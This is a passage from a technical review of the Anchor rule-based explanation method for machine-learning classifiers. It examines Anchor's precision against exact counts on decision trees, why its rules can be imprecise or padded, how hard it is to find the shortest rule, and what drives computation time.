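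In the example, suppose the threshold is 0.93. Removing feature 1 leaves the precision at 1, so the feature stays out. Removing feature 2 as well lowers the precision to 15/16, which is still above the threshold. Removing feature 3 would lower it to 21/32, so the explanation is feature 3 alone. With a threshold of 0.95, the procedure would keep feature 2 as well.

The procedure's one weakness is that precision sometimes rises when a rule loses a condition. For example, a rule that fixes only feature 1 at 4 has a precision of 5/8, slightly lower than the 21/32 for a rule with no conditions. A set of features can therefore fail the threshold whenever it loses a single feature, yet pass it after losing two. This rarely mattered in the experiment. For every dataset and threshold, at least 96.4% of the results had no smaller subset that met the threshold.

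Izza and colleagues also give a slower method that uses a solver to find the smallest possible set. For classifiers written as general logic circuits, finding such a set is hard for NP^PP, a class of problems that combine a search with a count. The researchers consider an exact solution impractical in that case. Decision trees are easier because the counting takes little work.

### Results on seven trees

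Izza and colleagues trained one tree on each of seven public datasets, with a maximum depth of 16. They picked 500 training instances at random from each dataset, or all of them if there were fewer, and explained each instance with Anchor at its default threshold of 0.95. They ran Anchor once with the original training data and once with uniformly sampled data. The second run is the fairer one, because the exact count treats all inputs as equally likely. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the work, reprints the same figures.

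All values in the table are averages except the longest anchor. The path length is the number of tests, and the off-path share is the percentage of an anchor's features that the path doesn't test.

| Dataset | Path length | Anchor's data | Features in anchor | Longest anchor | Off-path share | Exact precision | Anchor time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 10.7 | training | 7.0 | 12 | 26.8% | 76.8% | 0.96 |
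| adult | 10.7 | uniform | 10.0 | 12 | 29.4% | 93.7% | 2.20 |
| dermatology | 5.1 | training | 4.8 | 31 | 58.1% | 32.9% | 3.10 |
| dermatology | 5.1 | uniform | 13.1 | 34 | 43.2% | 87.2% | 25.13 |
| kr-vs-kp | 6.6 | training | 7.9 | 36 | 44.8% | 69.4% | 1.94 |
| kr-vs-kp | 6.6 | uniform | 3.6 | 12 | 16.6% | 97.3% | 1.81 |
| letter | 11.8 | training | 13.2 | 16 | 43.1% | 71.3% | 12.22 |
| letter | 11.8 | uniform | 13.7 | 16 | 47.3% | 66.3% | 10.15 |
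| soybean | 7.3 | training | 8.6 | 35 | 55.4% | 33.6% | 5.43 |
| soybean | 7.3 | uniform | 19.2 | 35 | 66.0% | 75.0% | 38.96 |
| spambase | 8.5 | training | 6.3 | 38 | 65.3% | 63.3% | 24.12 |
| spambase | 8.5 | uniform | 28.0 | 57 | 86.2% | 65.3% | 834.70 |
| texture | 6.6 | training | 16.5 | 40 | 80.6% | 32.2% | 532.42 |
| texture | 6.6 | uniform | 17.5 | 40 | 84.4% | 31.6% | 402.07 |

The next table gives the corresponding averages for the two methods that read the tree. The columns for a 100% threshold are for explanations with no exceptions.

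| Dataset | Nodes in tree | Path-based: features at 100% | Path-based: features at 95% | Path-based: precision at 95% | Smallest set: features at 95% | Smallest set: time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 1,241 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 98.6% | 6.2 | 5.36 |
| dermatology | 71 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 99.7% | 4.1 | 0.37 |
| kr-vs-kp | 231 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 98.1% | 3.9 | 0.97 |
| letter | 3,261 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 99.5% | 8.0 | 18.28 |
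| soybean | 219 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 99.8% | 6.4 | 0.95 |
| spambase | 141 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 96.5% | 3.7 | 2.16 |
| texture | 257 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 99.4% | 5.4 | 2.19 |

Anchor's best result was on kr-vs-kp, a dataset of chess endgames. With uniform samples, its rules averaged 3.6 features and 97.3% precision. They were slightly shorter than the path-based explanations and nearly as precise. About one feature in six was off the path. This run was the only one of the fourteen in which average precision reached Anchor's threshold.

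Switching from training data to uniform samples raised average precision on five of the seven datasets, by more than 15 percentage points on four of them. On dermatology, it rose from 32.9% to 87.2%. Much of the shortfall with training data therefore comes from testing rules on a different distribution from the one Anchor used, as in the model-counting test on neural networks. But precision barely changed on spambase and texture, and it fell on letter.

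They also made most of the rules longer. On adult, anchors from uniform data had 10.0 features and a precision of 93.7%, while the path-based explanations had 6.3 features and a precision of 98.6%. So for a typical instance, there was a rule both shorter and more precise than Anchor's. A rule can be much shorter if it is allowed a few exceptions and these are counted exactly. On spambase, lowering the threshold from 100% to 95% cut the path-based explanations from 7.5 features to 3.8, whereas Anchor's rules at the same nominal 95% threshold had 28.0 features with uniform data.

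The path-based procedure took at most 0.01 seconds on average, compared with almost 14 minutes for each anchor in the slowest run. A second table in the first paper covers only instances whose exact explanations have more than seven features. At a threshold of 100%, it lists path-based times of 1.20 to 1.66 seconds, which are too long to be consistent with the main table. On adult, the 160 instances with a time of 1.24 seconds would alone raise the average for all 500 to about 0.40 seconds, but the main table lists 0.00. This inconsistency doesn't undermine the comparison with Anchor, because at 95%, the threshold that matches Anchor's, no average in the second table is above 0.03 seconds.

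### When an off-path feature is a good reason

A high off-path share may not mean that Anchor names the wrong features. Suppose a model predicts "yes" whenever A or B is true. One tree for this model tests A first and tests B only if A is false. For an instance in which both are true, the decision path contains only A.

The rule "B is true" therefore uses only off-path features. Yet any input with B true gets the prediction "yes", whatever the value of A, and the rule's one condition is needed to guarantee that prediction. The rule is thus an abductive explanation, just like "A is true". If the four possible inputs are equally likely, both rules have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/2, so Anchor's criteria don't favor either.

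Another tree for the same model tests B first. It makes the same prediction for every input, but the decision path of the same instance now contains only B. A model-agnostic method can't distinguish these trees, because it uses only their predictions. If it returns "A is true" for both, it names an off-path feature for the second tree, and if it returns "B is true" for both, it names one for the first. A method that works by queries therefore can't be expected to have an off-path share of zero. The path-based procedure always has one, because it starts with the path's features and only removes some of them.

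Being on the path doesn't make a feature relevant either. In the three-feature example, the path tests all three features, though two are enough to guarantee the prediction. On adult, the paths had 10.7 tests on average, but a guaranteed explanation needed only 6.9 features. (Part of this difference arises because a path can test the same numeric feature more than once.)

A better question is whether the rule needs each of its conditions. In the rule "A and B are both true", either condition could be removed without any loss of precision, whichever of them the tree tested. Marques-Silva's proposal to validate anchors as abductive explanations handles such cases correctly, because the definition of an abductive explanation doesn't refer to paths. "B is true" passes, while "A and B are both true" fails the requirement that no smaller set of conditions be sufficient. For rules that are allowed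 some exceptions, one could use the counting formula to check whether the precision stays above the threshold when a condition is removed.

Izza and colleagues could have run this check on Anchor's rules but don't report doing so. Their off-path column combines features that are valid alternative reasons with features that contribute nothing. It also doesn't separate features tested on other branches of the tree, which can affect a prediction, from features the tree never tests, which can't.

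If an anchor contains every feature on the path, those features already guarantee the prediction, so any off-path feature can be removed from the rule. An off-path feature can be necessary only if the rule leaves out part of the path.

### The texture dataset

Anchors for the texture dataset did leave out some of the features on the tree's path. A rule from training data had 16.5 features on average, and 80.6% of them were off the path, so it contained roughly three of the six or seven features that the tree had tested. The other thirteen features in the rule could in principle have made up for the missing ones, as B does for A.

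On average, only 32.2% of the inputs that satisfied a rule got the same prediction as the instance, so typical rules were far from being valid alternative reasons. These rules are imprecise rather than padded in the strict sense, because a padded rule has to meet its precision threshold. They are also three times as long as the path-based explanations, which averaged 5.4 features and had a precision of 99.4%.

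For texture, there is hardly any sign that Anchor found features that the tree had used. The dataset has 40 features, and about 84% of randomly picked features would be off the path. The observed shares were 80.6% and 84.4%. On spambase, which has 57 features, the random share would be about 85%, and anchors from uniform data had 86.2%. Anchor clearly did find features that the tree had used for the chess positions in kr-vs-kp. Random rules there would have an off-path share of more than 80%, but Anchor's rules had 44.8% with training data and 16.6% with uniform data.

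In real data, an off-path feature may correlate with one on the path, but this doesn't justify including a feature that the tree never tests. Anchor inserts the rule's values into other rows and leaves the rest of each row unchanged, so fixing such a feature can't raise the rule's true precision, however strong the correlation. The result for texture was no better with uniformly sampled data, which has no correlations between features.

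### Intervals and fixed values

The precision figures for numeric data are somewhat uncertain, because an anchor allows an interval, such as an age between 37 and 48, while the exact count fixes the instance's own value, such as 38. In their extended version, Izza, Huang and colleagues discuss a related choice for explanations of trees, which can fix a feature at its exact value or allow any value consistent with the decision path. They chose fixed values for consistency. Neither version of the paper explains how they converted Anchor's intervals.

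The simplest conversion would keep the feature and replace the interval with the instance's exact value. In most cases this should raise the rule's precision. Suppose the tree splits age at 40 and the instance has age 38. The interval from 37 to 48 contains people on both sides of the split, so the original rule may have exceptions. Fixing the age at 38 removes everyone on the other side of the split. The exact value can sometimes lower precision, but the conversion probably didn't cause averages as low as 32%.

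Numeric features do seem to matter, though. With uniform samples, the three lowest precisions were on letter, spambase and texture, whose features are all numeric. The highest was on kr-vs-kp, whose features are all categorical and need no intervals. But this pattern comes from only seven datasets, and those with numeric features also differ in other ways, such as how many values each feature can take.

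The average precision of 31.6% in the uniform run on texture is particularly hard to explain. In that run, Anchor's samples and the exact count were supposed to follow the same distribution, so the rules that Anchor accepted at a threshold of 0.95 should have had a precision of about 95%, or more if fixing the exact values helped.

One possible reason is that the intervals were too coarse for many of the rules to qualify, and that Anchor returned its best failed candidates, as Seldon's code does. This would also fit the length of the rules. Another is that the samples were not uniform. Izza and colleagues remark that Anchor's implementation can generate samples from outside the input distribution. The count itself could also be the reason, because it needs a finite list of values for each feature, and the researchers don't describe how they made these lists for continuous measurements.

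Anchor reports its own estimate of each rule's precision, and these estimates would help to show why the exact precision was so low. If they were also near 32%, Anchor returned rules despite estimating their precision as low. If they were near 95%, either the sampling or the conversion was at fault. The tables give only the exact precision. Without the estimates, the texture figures are better evidence that Anchor performed badly on that tree than of how imprecise an accepted rule can be.

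### Models with known reasons

Izza and colleagues write that earlier work had pointed out the same trend, citing Ignatiev's *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* (2020). That paper is a short overview of the group's work and doesn't count off-path features. Its main table repeats the 2019 results for boosted trees, in which few anchors were both correct and reducible, and adds a column for SHAP.

The closest thing to off-path features in Ignatiev's paper is the inclusion of hair and teeth in the pit viper rule. No tree in the model tests these features, so they can't be alternative reasons as B was, and including them is a clearer error than including ordinary off-path features. But this is only one rule for a toy model.

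A more systematic approach is to build models for which the correct explanation of each decision is known in advance. Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, developed a way to generate such classifiers. He argues that the usual tests measure only how well an explainer reproduces the model's decisions, which it can do perfectly while giving the wrong reasons for them.

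Generating the classifier itself has an advantage over generating only the data. A model trained on data generated from a known rule may learn a different rule that fits the data equally well, and an explanation that describes the model correctly would then count as wrong. A generated classifier avoids this problem because it is not trained.

The "A or B" example is a problem for this kind of test too. According to an online guide to evaluation methods from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, a test can measure whether an explanation is faithful when the correct answer comes from the way the data was generated, but only whether it is plausible when the answer comes from human judgement. The guide lists a requirement for the first type of test, which is that the data encode exactly one reason. An instance with both A and B true has two, and a test that accepts only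 one will mark the other as an error.

One way to avoid this problem is to list all the exact explanations and find the features that occur most often. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) did this for naive Bayes classifiers, in which each feature value adds a fixed amount to the score of each class. For an anchor with k features, the researchers counted how many were among the k features that occurred most often in the exact explanations. For SHAP, they compared the five features with the largest weights to the five that occurred most often.

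The paper describes both methods as "successful at hitting the most common features", with significant overlap in most cases. But in more than 2,000 instances, the anchor shared no feature with the list, and the researchers suggest that such explanations may rely on less influential features and deserve less trust. Izza, Huang and colleagues later summarised the same work as showing no strong correlation between the two sets of features, which is harsher than the original wording.

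An anchor with no overlap can still be a good explanation. Suppose a model gives 3 points for A, 2 for B and 1 each for C and D, and predicts "yes" from 3 points upwards. An instance in which all four are true has three abductive explanations: "A", "B and C", and "B and D". The comparison uses only the most common feature, which is B, so if Anchor returns "A is true", the overlap is zero. Yet A alone guarantees the prediction. If all inputs are equally likely, this rule also covers half of them, while the other two explanations each cover a quarter, so it is the rule that Anchor is supposed to find. The 2,000 cases therefore include an unknown number of valid rules, and the researchers would have to check each anchor against the classifier to identify them.

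## Why does a search with a statistical guarantee return imprecise or padded rules?

With high probability, KL-LUCB picks a nearly optimal candidate in each round, and any rule the search accepts has a precision of at least τ. Both guarantees hold only for inputs drawn from the perturbation distribution D, and an accepted rule can still contain unneeded conditions.

Rules can therefore be imprecise or overlong for at least five reasons. Small examples prove that each can occur. The experiments described so far isolate only the first, the choice of distribution, so it is uncertain how many of the measured failures the other four explain.

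### Precision under another distribution

For tabular data, Anchor creates altered inputs by combining the rule's features with the rest of a random row. Each part is realistic on its own, but the sampler ignores any correlation between them.

Suppose the bank from our running example has records of 1,000 applicants. Of the 200 with a high income, 20 have a past default, and so do 20 of the 800 others. The model still approves anyone with a high income and no past default. The rule "high income" then has three different precisions:

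| Inputs that satisfy "high income" | No past default | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Real applicants | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Anchor's samples | 960 of 1,000 | 96% |
| All combinations equally likely | 1 of 2 | 50% |

With enough samples, Anchor would accept this rule at a threshold of 0.95, because the rule's precision is that high on the distribution Anchor samples from. But the model turns down one in ten real applicants with a high income.

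All the combinations in this example occur in the bank's records, but in different proportions. In other cases the two parts of a sample contradict each other, as when a rule fixes "never married" and the random row belongs to a husband. The model then makes a prediction for a kind of input it never saw in training, and Anchor counts the result like any other.

The same mismatch can pad a rule. Suppose an income model tests marital status, and every husband in the data is married. For real people, "husband" would be enough. But in Anchor's samples, marital status comes from a random row, so many of the husbands are unmarried. This lowers the estimated precision of "husband" alone, so the search may add "married" to the rule.

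Precision also changes when the model moves to a new population. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define the sufficiency of an explanation as the probability that another input it applies to gets the same prediction. For an anchor, sufficiency is its precision over the inputs that arise in practice. They conclude that users may have to measure sufficiency again in each new setting. For example, an explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

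The distribution's effect follows from the definition of precision, and Izza and colleagues saw it on most of their trees in runs with uniform samples. The distribution can't explain their result for the texture dataset, though, so it probably isn't the only cause.

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) proves that the default sampler for text can cause a relevant word to be left out of the rule. The sampler replaces each word outside the rule with probability 1/2 and treats every occurrence of a repeated word separately. Suppose a model calls a review positive exactly when it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs m times in the review, at least one copy survives with probability 1 − 1/2^m, so the rule "good" has that precision.

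With four copies of "very", the rule "good" has a precision of 93.75%, so the rule must include both words. With five, its precision is 96.9%, so "good" qualifies alone, and Anchor chooses it because it is shorter. Lopardo and colleagues ran the official software 100 times on a review of each kind, and adding the fifth copy removed "very" from most of the rules. The rule "good" is badly wrong for ordinary reviews, because the model classifies every review that contains "good" but not "very" as negative. LIME's sampler removes all copies of a word together, so repeating a word doesn't make it more likely to remain in a sample.

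### Intervals that miss the model's thresholds

Suppose a model uses only age and predicts yes for everyone aged 40 or under. The quartiles of age are 28, 37 and 48, as in the earlier example, and the instance is a 38-year-old. The available conditions are "over 28", "over 37" and "at most 48". If a quarter of people fall into each interval and ages are spread evenly between 38 and 48, the best rule is "age at most 48", with a precision of 76%.

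No condition on another feature can raise this figure, because the model uses no other feature. The search still adds such conditions until no candidates remain. Seldon's code then returns the failed candidate with the highest observed precision. Many candidates have the same true precision of 76%, so sampling noise determines which one is returned and how many irrelevant conditions it contains.

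This is certain for the age model, but it is only a plausible explanation for the low precision that Izza and colleagues found on all-numeric datasets. Other researchers have also seen reason to change the intervals. Lopardo and colleagues mention a version of Anchor that learns intervals that separate the classes, and a related method that needs no intervals.

### Conditions added one at a time

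A greedy search works well when each relevant feature raises precision by itself, but some features matter only in combination. Consider a model that outputs yes if exactly one of A and B is true, regardless of a third feature, C. The eight possible inputs are equally likely. In the instance being explained, A is true, B is false and C is true.

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 1/2 | 1 |
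| A is true | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B is false | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C is true | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A is true and B is false | 1 | 1/4 |
| A is true and C is true | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B is false and C is true | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 1 | 1/8 |

Each condition alone has a precision of 1/2, so the first pick is arbitrary. A search that keeps one candidate finds the correct pair in the next round if it starts with A or B. If it starts with C, it can only add conditions, so it ends with all three, even though C is unnecessary.

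KL-LUCB's guarantee holds in every round, but it applies to each round separately, so a series of good choices can still produce a padded rule. Picking C in the first round is not an error, because C is as good as any other candidate in that round.

Keeping two candidates avoids the problem here. At least one of the two must be A or B, and the next round tries it with every other condition. Widening the beam helps less reliably when there are more irrelevant features. With 30 of them, a search that keeps one candidate adds conditions in random order and picks ten irrelevant ones on average before it reaches A or B. Even the beam of ten that Ribeiro and colleagues used has a 47% chance of keeping neither A nor B after the first round.

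The table shows that greedy search can pad a rule. How often this happens in practice depends on how many models contain features that matter only in combination, which the tests of Anchor did not cover. In the loan example, each relevant feature has some effect alone, so greedy search has little trouble finding them.

### Conditions that lower precision

Adding a condition can also lower precision, as it did in Izza and colleagues' three-feature tree. Suppose a model outputs yes if C is false or A is true, and A and C are both true in the instance. Of the four equally likely inputs, only the one with C true and A false gets a no, so the empty rule has a precision of 3/4. The rule "C is true" excludes two inputs that get a yes, which lowers the precision to 1/2.

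In this case the drop does no harm, because "A is true" has a precision of 1 and the search picks it immediately. A drop causes trouble when the conditions that a rule needs are the ones that lower precision at first. Suppose a model predicts yes whenever A and B are both true or both false. Each is true for a third of inputs, independently of the other, and both are true in the instance. C is again irrelevant.

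The two features agree in 5/9 of inputs (both true in 1/9 and both false in 4/9), so the empty rule has a precision of 56%. Adding "A is true" lowers it to 33%, since B is true only a third of the time, and adding "B is true" does the same. Adding C leaves it at 56%. That is 22 percentage points higher than with A or B, which exceeds the default tolerances in both the 2018 paper and Seldon's library, so KL-LUCB will almost certainly pick C. The statistical guarantee makes this wrong choice more likely, because C really does give the highest precision at this step and more accurate estimates make that clearer.

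With twelve irrelevant features, a search that keeps one candidate would normally add all twelve before A or B. The final rule would have 14 conditions, although two are enough. A beam of ten would also drop both A and B in the first round, since more than ten other candidates have higher precision.

These examples show that the fault can occur, but not that it is common. Such drops rarely mattered in Izza and colleagues' path-based procedure. However, that procedure starts with a rule that already works and removes conditions from it, so unlike Anchor, it never has to get past an early drop.

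### Rare classes and decision boundaries

Some rules are long because the prediction needs many conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues expect this for very rare classes and for instances near a decision boundary.

A rule for a rare class tends to need more conditions to reach a given precision, because the odds of that class start lower. If a model predicts fraud for 1% of inputs, the odds of that prediction start at 1 to 99. A precision of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the conditions must together multiply the odds by 1,881. If each condition triples the odds, the rule needs seven. For a class that makes up half of all predictions, the odds start at 1 to 1, and three such conditions are enough. Real conditions overlap in the information they provide, so they often raise the odds by less than this. Ribeiro and colleagues print example anchors for boosted trees trained on balanced versions of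 the datasets, so the short rules among those examples are little evidence about rare classes.

The 2018 paper gives one example of the effect of a decision boundary, the income prediction with nine conditions mentioned earlier. The model gave the person a 57% probability of earning more than 50,000 dollars, and almost any change to the instance reversed the prediction. The rule constrains every feature except type of employer, capital gains and working hours. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's weights may be more useful in such cases, although readers may still apply them too widely. The paper doesn't report whether the rule would have qualified with fewer than nine conditions, and a single example doesn't show how common the effect is.

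### No limit on length, and no easy way to the shortest rule

In the extreme case, every instance lies on a boundary. This happens with a model that predicts yes if an odd number of its yes/no features are true, because changing any one feature reverses the prediction. If all inputs are equally likely, a rule that leaves even one feature free has a precision of 1/2, so the only rule that qualifies is the one with every feature. Although that rule is as long as possible, it isn't padded, because it needs every feature.

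No method can therefore guarantee both high precision and short rules for every model. The only general limit on the length of an anchor is the number of available conditions.

Many models have short rules, but finding the shortest is hard. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) review what is known about rules that fix some features at their values in the instance. For decision trees, it is NP-hard to decide whether any rule with at most k features reaches a given precision, which means that no known algorithm can do so quickly in every case. For neural networks, the problem is NP^PP-hard, which is harder still.

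Accepting a rule that is only close to the shortest doesn't make the search much easier. For both decision trees and neural networks with d features, it is NP-hard to guarantee a rule within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, for any α above zero. Listing all d features gives a rule at most d times as long as the shortest without any search, so in the worst case a fast algorithm can guarantee little better.

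These results apply to Anchor's aim of finding the rule with the greatest coverage. When each feature is equally likely to be yes or no, each condition halves the coverage, so that rule is also the shortest. Being able only to query the tree can't make the problem easier, because anyone who has the tree can answer those queries.

Some cases are easy even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Izza and colleagues' solver found the smallest explanations for all seven of their trees in seconds. Koriche and colleagues cite a more encouraging result by Blanc and others for models that one can only query. If a decision tree of depth k agrees with the model on at least a share τ of inputs, then for most instances one can build a rule of k features and precision τ from the tree's decision path. So short rules exist for most predictions of any model that a shallow tree matches closely, but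 Anchor's search may not find them.

Hardness explains why Anchor uses a heuristic search and why its rules may be longer than the shortest possible. It hardly justifies padding, since removing each condition in turn and re-estimating the precision takes at most one test per condition.

### Can ignored features enter a rule?

Lopardo and colleagues analyse a version of Anchor for text that examines every possible rule instead of searching step by step. It considers every non-empty selection of words from the document and discards those with a precision below 95%. It keeps the shortest of the rest, and among these the most precise, breaking any remaining ties at random. Their proofs apply to models that turn a text into word counts, weight rare words more heavily and disregard word order.

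If the exhaustive version knows the exact precision of every rule, it never selects a word that the model ignores. The proof is short. Removing an ignored word doesn't change the precision, so a rule with such a word always loses to the same rule without it. (There is one exception that the proof overlooks. The paper doesn't allow empty rules, so if the model ignores every word, any rule must contain an ignored one.)

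This result no longer holds when precision is estimated from samples. Suppose two rules both have a true precision of exactly 95%, and the longer one has an extra word that the model ignores. The estimates may come out at 94% for the shorter rule and 96% for the longer one, so only the longer one qualifies. Lopardo and colleagues state that both the exhaustive version with estimated precision and the default software can select ignored words, so sampling error can pad a rule even without a greedy search.

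More samples would reduce the problem, but a guarantee requires a large number of them. The researchers prove that the estimated and exact versions agree if every estimate is within 1.25 percentage points of the true value and one rule has a precision of at least 98.75%, while every other rule of the same length has at most 96.25%. By their formula, a 95% chance that the estimates are that accurate requires about 36,000 samples per rule for an 11-word review, the average length in one of their datasets. Such bounds are conservative, and the researchers report that the default software and the exhaustive version with estimated precision give very similar results in practice.

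Chance affects the result more when no candidate is clearly best. Lopardo and colleagues ran the software ten times per review on reviews that the model classified as positive, then compared the words in the anchors with the influential words that their theory predicts. To extend the theory to neural networks, they measured a word's influence by how much the output changes when the word's value changes slightly, giving more weight to rare words.

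The table gives the average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. A value of 1 means the sets are identical. "Less confident" documents are those for which the model's predicted probability was below 0.85.

| Model | Restaurants, all | Restaurants, less confident | Yelp, all | Yelp, less confident | IMDB, all | IMDB, less confident |
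|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Network, 3 layers | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Network, 10 layers | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Network, 20 layers | 0.73 | no figure | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

In almost every comparison, the match with the theory's predictions is closer when the model is less confident. The researchers' explanation is that many rules qualify when a prediction stays the same after most words are removed. An anchor for a confident prediction may therefore be valid but include words with little influence. However, the table measures only agreement with the theory, not how many of the selected words the model ignored.

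### What an imprecise rule reveals about the model

A rule with exceptions can be uninformative about a complicated model, even when its precision is known exactly and the search is perfect. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal basis for this.

Their definition starts with a class of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees. Seeing the prediction for the instance narrows the class to models that make this prediction. Seeing an anchor and its exact precision narrows it further, to models for which the rule has that precision. The anchor is informative if the remaining class is less flexible than before. As a measure of flexibility, Günther and colleagues use the Rademacher complexity, which is the ability of a class G to fit random labels:

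R(G) = expected value of the maximum, over all g in G, of (1/n) × (s₁g(z₁) + … + sₙg(zₙ))

Here z₁ to zₙ are random inputs, and each label s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The models' outputs lie between −1 and 1, and their sign determines the predicted class. The complexity is 1 if, for every possible set of labels, the model class contains a model that matches them.

The negative result applies to anchors with a precision below 1, decision trees of any depth, and numeric inputs whose distribution has a density, so no single point has positive probability. Suppose a rule has a precision of 95%, and we give random labels to 100 inputs that satisfy it. A deep enough tree can put each of these inputs in its own leaf, and the leaves can be so small that together they contain almost none of the probability. The rest of the tree can then bring the rule's precision to exactly 95%. The anchor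 therefore doesn't exclude any labelling of the 100 inputs, and the class of trees consistent with it is as flexible as the class without the anchor.

The argument doesn't hold for trees of limited size or for perfect anchors, which have a precision of exactly 1. A tree with a depth of at most K has at most 2^K leaves, so it can't isolate an unlimited number of exceptions. If a perfect anchor has positive coverage, a tree consistent with it can't give covered inputs the opposite label, except on a set of inputs with zero probability.

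The proof doesn't apply to purely categorical data, where a leaf can't be smaller than a single combination of values. The definition is also only yes-or-no, and Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

An anchor that is uninformative in this sense can still be useful. If the next applicant comes from the distribution used to calculate the rule's precision and satisfies the rule, the model will make the stated prediction with a probability of 95%. But an auditor who knows nothing else about the model can't use the rule to work out how it treats 100 particular applicants, because the model could refuse every one of them and the rule could still have 95% precision.

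## What determines how long an anchor takes to compute, and how far can that be shortened?

A rule with many conditions is slow to compute as well as narrow. Anchor adds one condition per round, and every round needs new model queries, which take up most of the running time. Yu and colleagues, who developed a faster version called MAnchors, estimate the average time for one explanation. Apart from a constant factor, it is

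k × n × log(n) × log(n/τ) × T

where k is the number of conditions in the finished rule, n is the number of features and T is the time of one model query.

The factor k is the number of rounds. Each round tries every condition that the rule doesn't yet contain, which gives up to n candidates, or more if numeric features supply several conditions each. The two logarithms stand for the number of samples per candidate. With more candidates, a poor one is more likely to look good by luck, so each needs a larger sample. Each sample takes one query of length T.

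The τ in the formula is probably a typo for δ. In Seldon's code, the confidence limits for comparing candidates depend on δ and the number of candidates, but not on the precision threshold. The formula also seems to exaggerate the effect of many candidates. When their number rises from 12 to 100, the formula's two logarithms more than triple the samples per candidate, but we calculate that the samples increase by less than a third in Seldon's code.

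### How rounds, samples and query time multiply

As an illustration, suppose a dataset has 12 features with one condition each, every candidate needs 200 samples on average, and queries account for all the running time. For a rule with two conditions, the search tests 12 candidates in the first round and 11 in the second, which takes 23 × 200 = 4,600 queries. A rule with eight conditions takes 68 candidates and 13,600 queries.

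| Rule | Queries | Fast model (0.1 milliseconds per query) | Slow model (20 milliseconds per query) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conditions | 4,600 | 0.46 seconds | 92 seconds |
| Eight conditions | 13,600 | 1.36 seconds | 272 seconds |

The longer rule takes three times as long and the slower model 200 times as long, so the two together take almost 600 times as long. More features also require more queries, and with 48 features even the two-condition rule would need 19,000. In Izza and colleagues' tests, anchors took about 2 seconds on kr-vs-kp but over 400 seconds on texture, which has a similar number of features but much longer anchors.

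A search takes longest when it finds no anchor, because it continues until it has used every condition. With 40 features, that means 820 candidates, compared with 79 for a two-condition rule. Seldon's code then runs one more comparison among the best candidates from all rounds to decide which failed rule to return.

### What the estimate leaves out

The number of samples depends heavily on how close the candidates are in precision. Suppose there are twelve candidates and Seldon's default settings. If the best has a precision of 90% and the next best 50%, a batch of 100 samples for each is usually enough to separate them. If both have a precision of 50%, KL-LUCB typically draws more than 1,000 samples for each before it stops. This number grows with the inverse square of the tolerance ε, so the 2018 paper's tolerance of 0.1 requires more than twice as many samples as Seldon's 0.15.

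KL-LUCB therefore needs the most queries when the candid rules differ least in precision. The earlier model that outputs yes if exactly one of A and B is true is a bad case, since all its candidates tie in the first round. For such cases, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a larger ε, a larger δ or a cap on the number of samples. Seldon's code has no such cap, but users can limit the number of conditions in a rule.

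Confirming that the chosen rule reaches the threshold takes further samples. In Seldon's code with a beam of one, the lower confidence limit on a rule's precision reaches a value q once

number of samples × KL(p, q) = ln(1/δ)

where p is the observed precision and KL(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between yes/no outcomes with probabilities p and q. With δ at 0.1, it takes about 93 samples to show that a rule with an observed precision of 99% is above 95%. For a rule at 96%, it takes about 2,040. Seldon's more lenient criterion, a lower limit above 90%, reduces the second figure to about 91.

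Yu and colleagues' estimate also omits the beam width. In the example with 12 features, a beam of one leaves 11 candidates for the second round, but a beam of ten leaves 65. The total for two rounds rises from 4,600 to 15,400 queries, and a wide search may continue after finding its first anchor, in case another has greater coverage. (Seldon's code has an option to stop at the first one.) Goerke and Lang, in a tutorial chapter on Anchor, do include the beam width B. For p features, their upper bound is

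B × p² + p² × (cost of choosing the B best of B × p candidates)

The bound allows for a rule that contains every feature. It is looser than necessary, because the search makes this choice once per round for at most p rounds, but it leads to the same conclusion, that Anchor becomes less efficient as the number of features grows.

Reusing samples shortens the computation somewhat. Seldon's code stores every altered input and its prediction, and when it forms a longer rule, it counts the stored inputs that already satisfy the new condition. For tables, these inputs differ slightly from fresh samples, because the code hasn't overwritten the value that the new condition tests.

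Creating the altered inputs can also be slow. If a language model fills the gaps in a text, the explainer has to run that model as well as the one it is explaining. By default, alibi fills all the gaps in a sentence in one pass, but it can also fill them one by one, which takes longer. Alibi's documentation describes a shortcut that creates only 10 masked sentences for every 100 samples and fills each in several ways. This can save a lot of time but makes the samples less varied.

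### Measured times

Ribeiro and colleagues reported only that their explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes. Yu and colleagues give the average time per explanation for six combinations of data and model. The table shows their averages for ordinary Anchor, measured on a server with four graphics processors with 24 GB of memory each, and 256 GB of system memory.

| Data | Inputs explained | Model | Average time (seconds) |
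|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 1,600 people | Boosted trees | 0.18 |
| Income (adult) | 1,600 people | Neural network, 3 layers | 0.23 |
| Income (adult) | 1,600 people | Random forest | 8.51 |
| Short film reviews | 2,100 reviews | Random forest | 32.10 |
| Short film reviews | 2,100 reviews | Llama 3 8B | 513.06 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 2,000 images | YOLOv8 | 61.34 |

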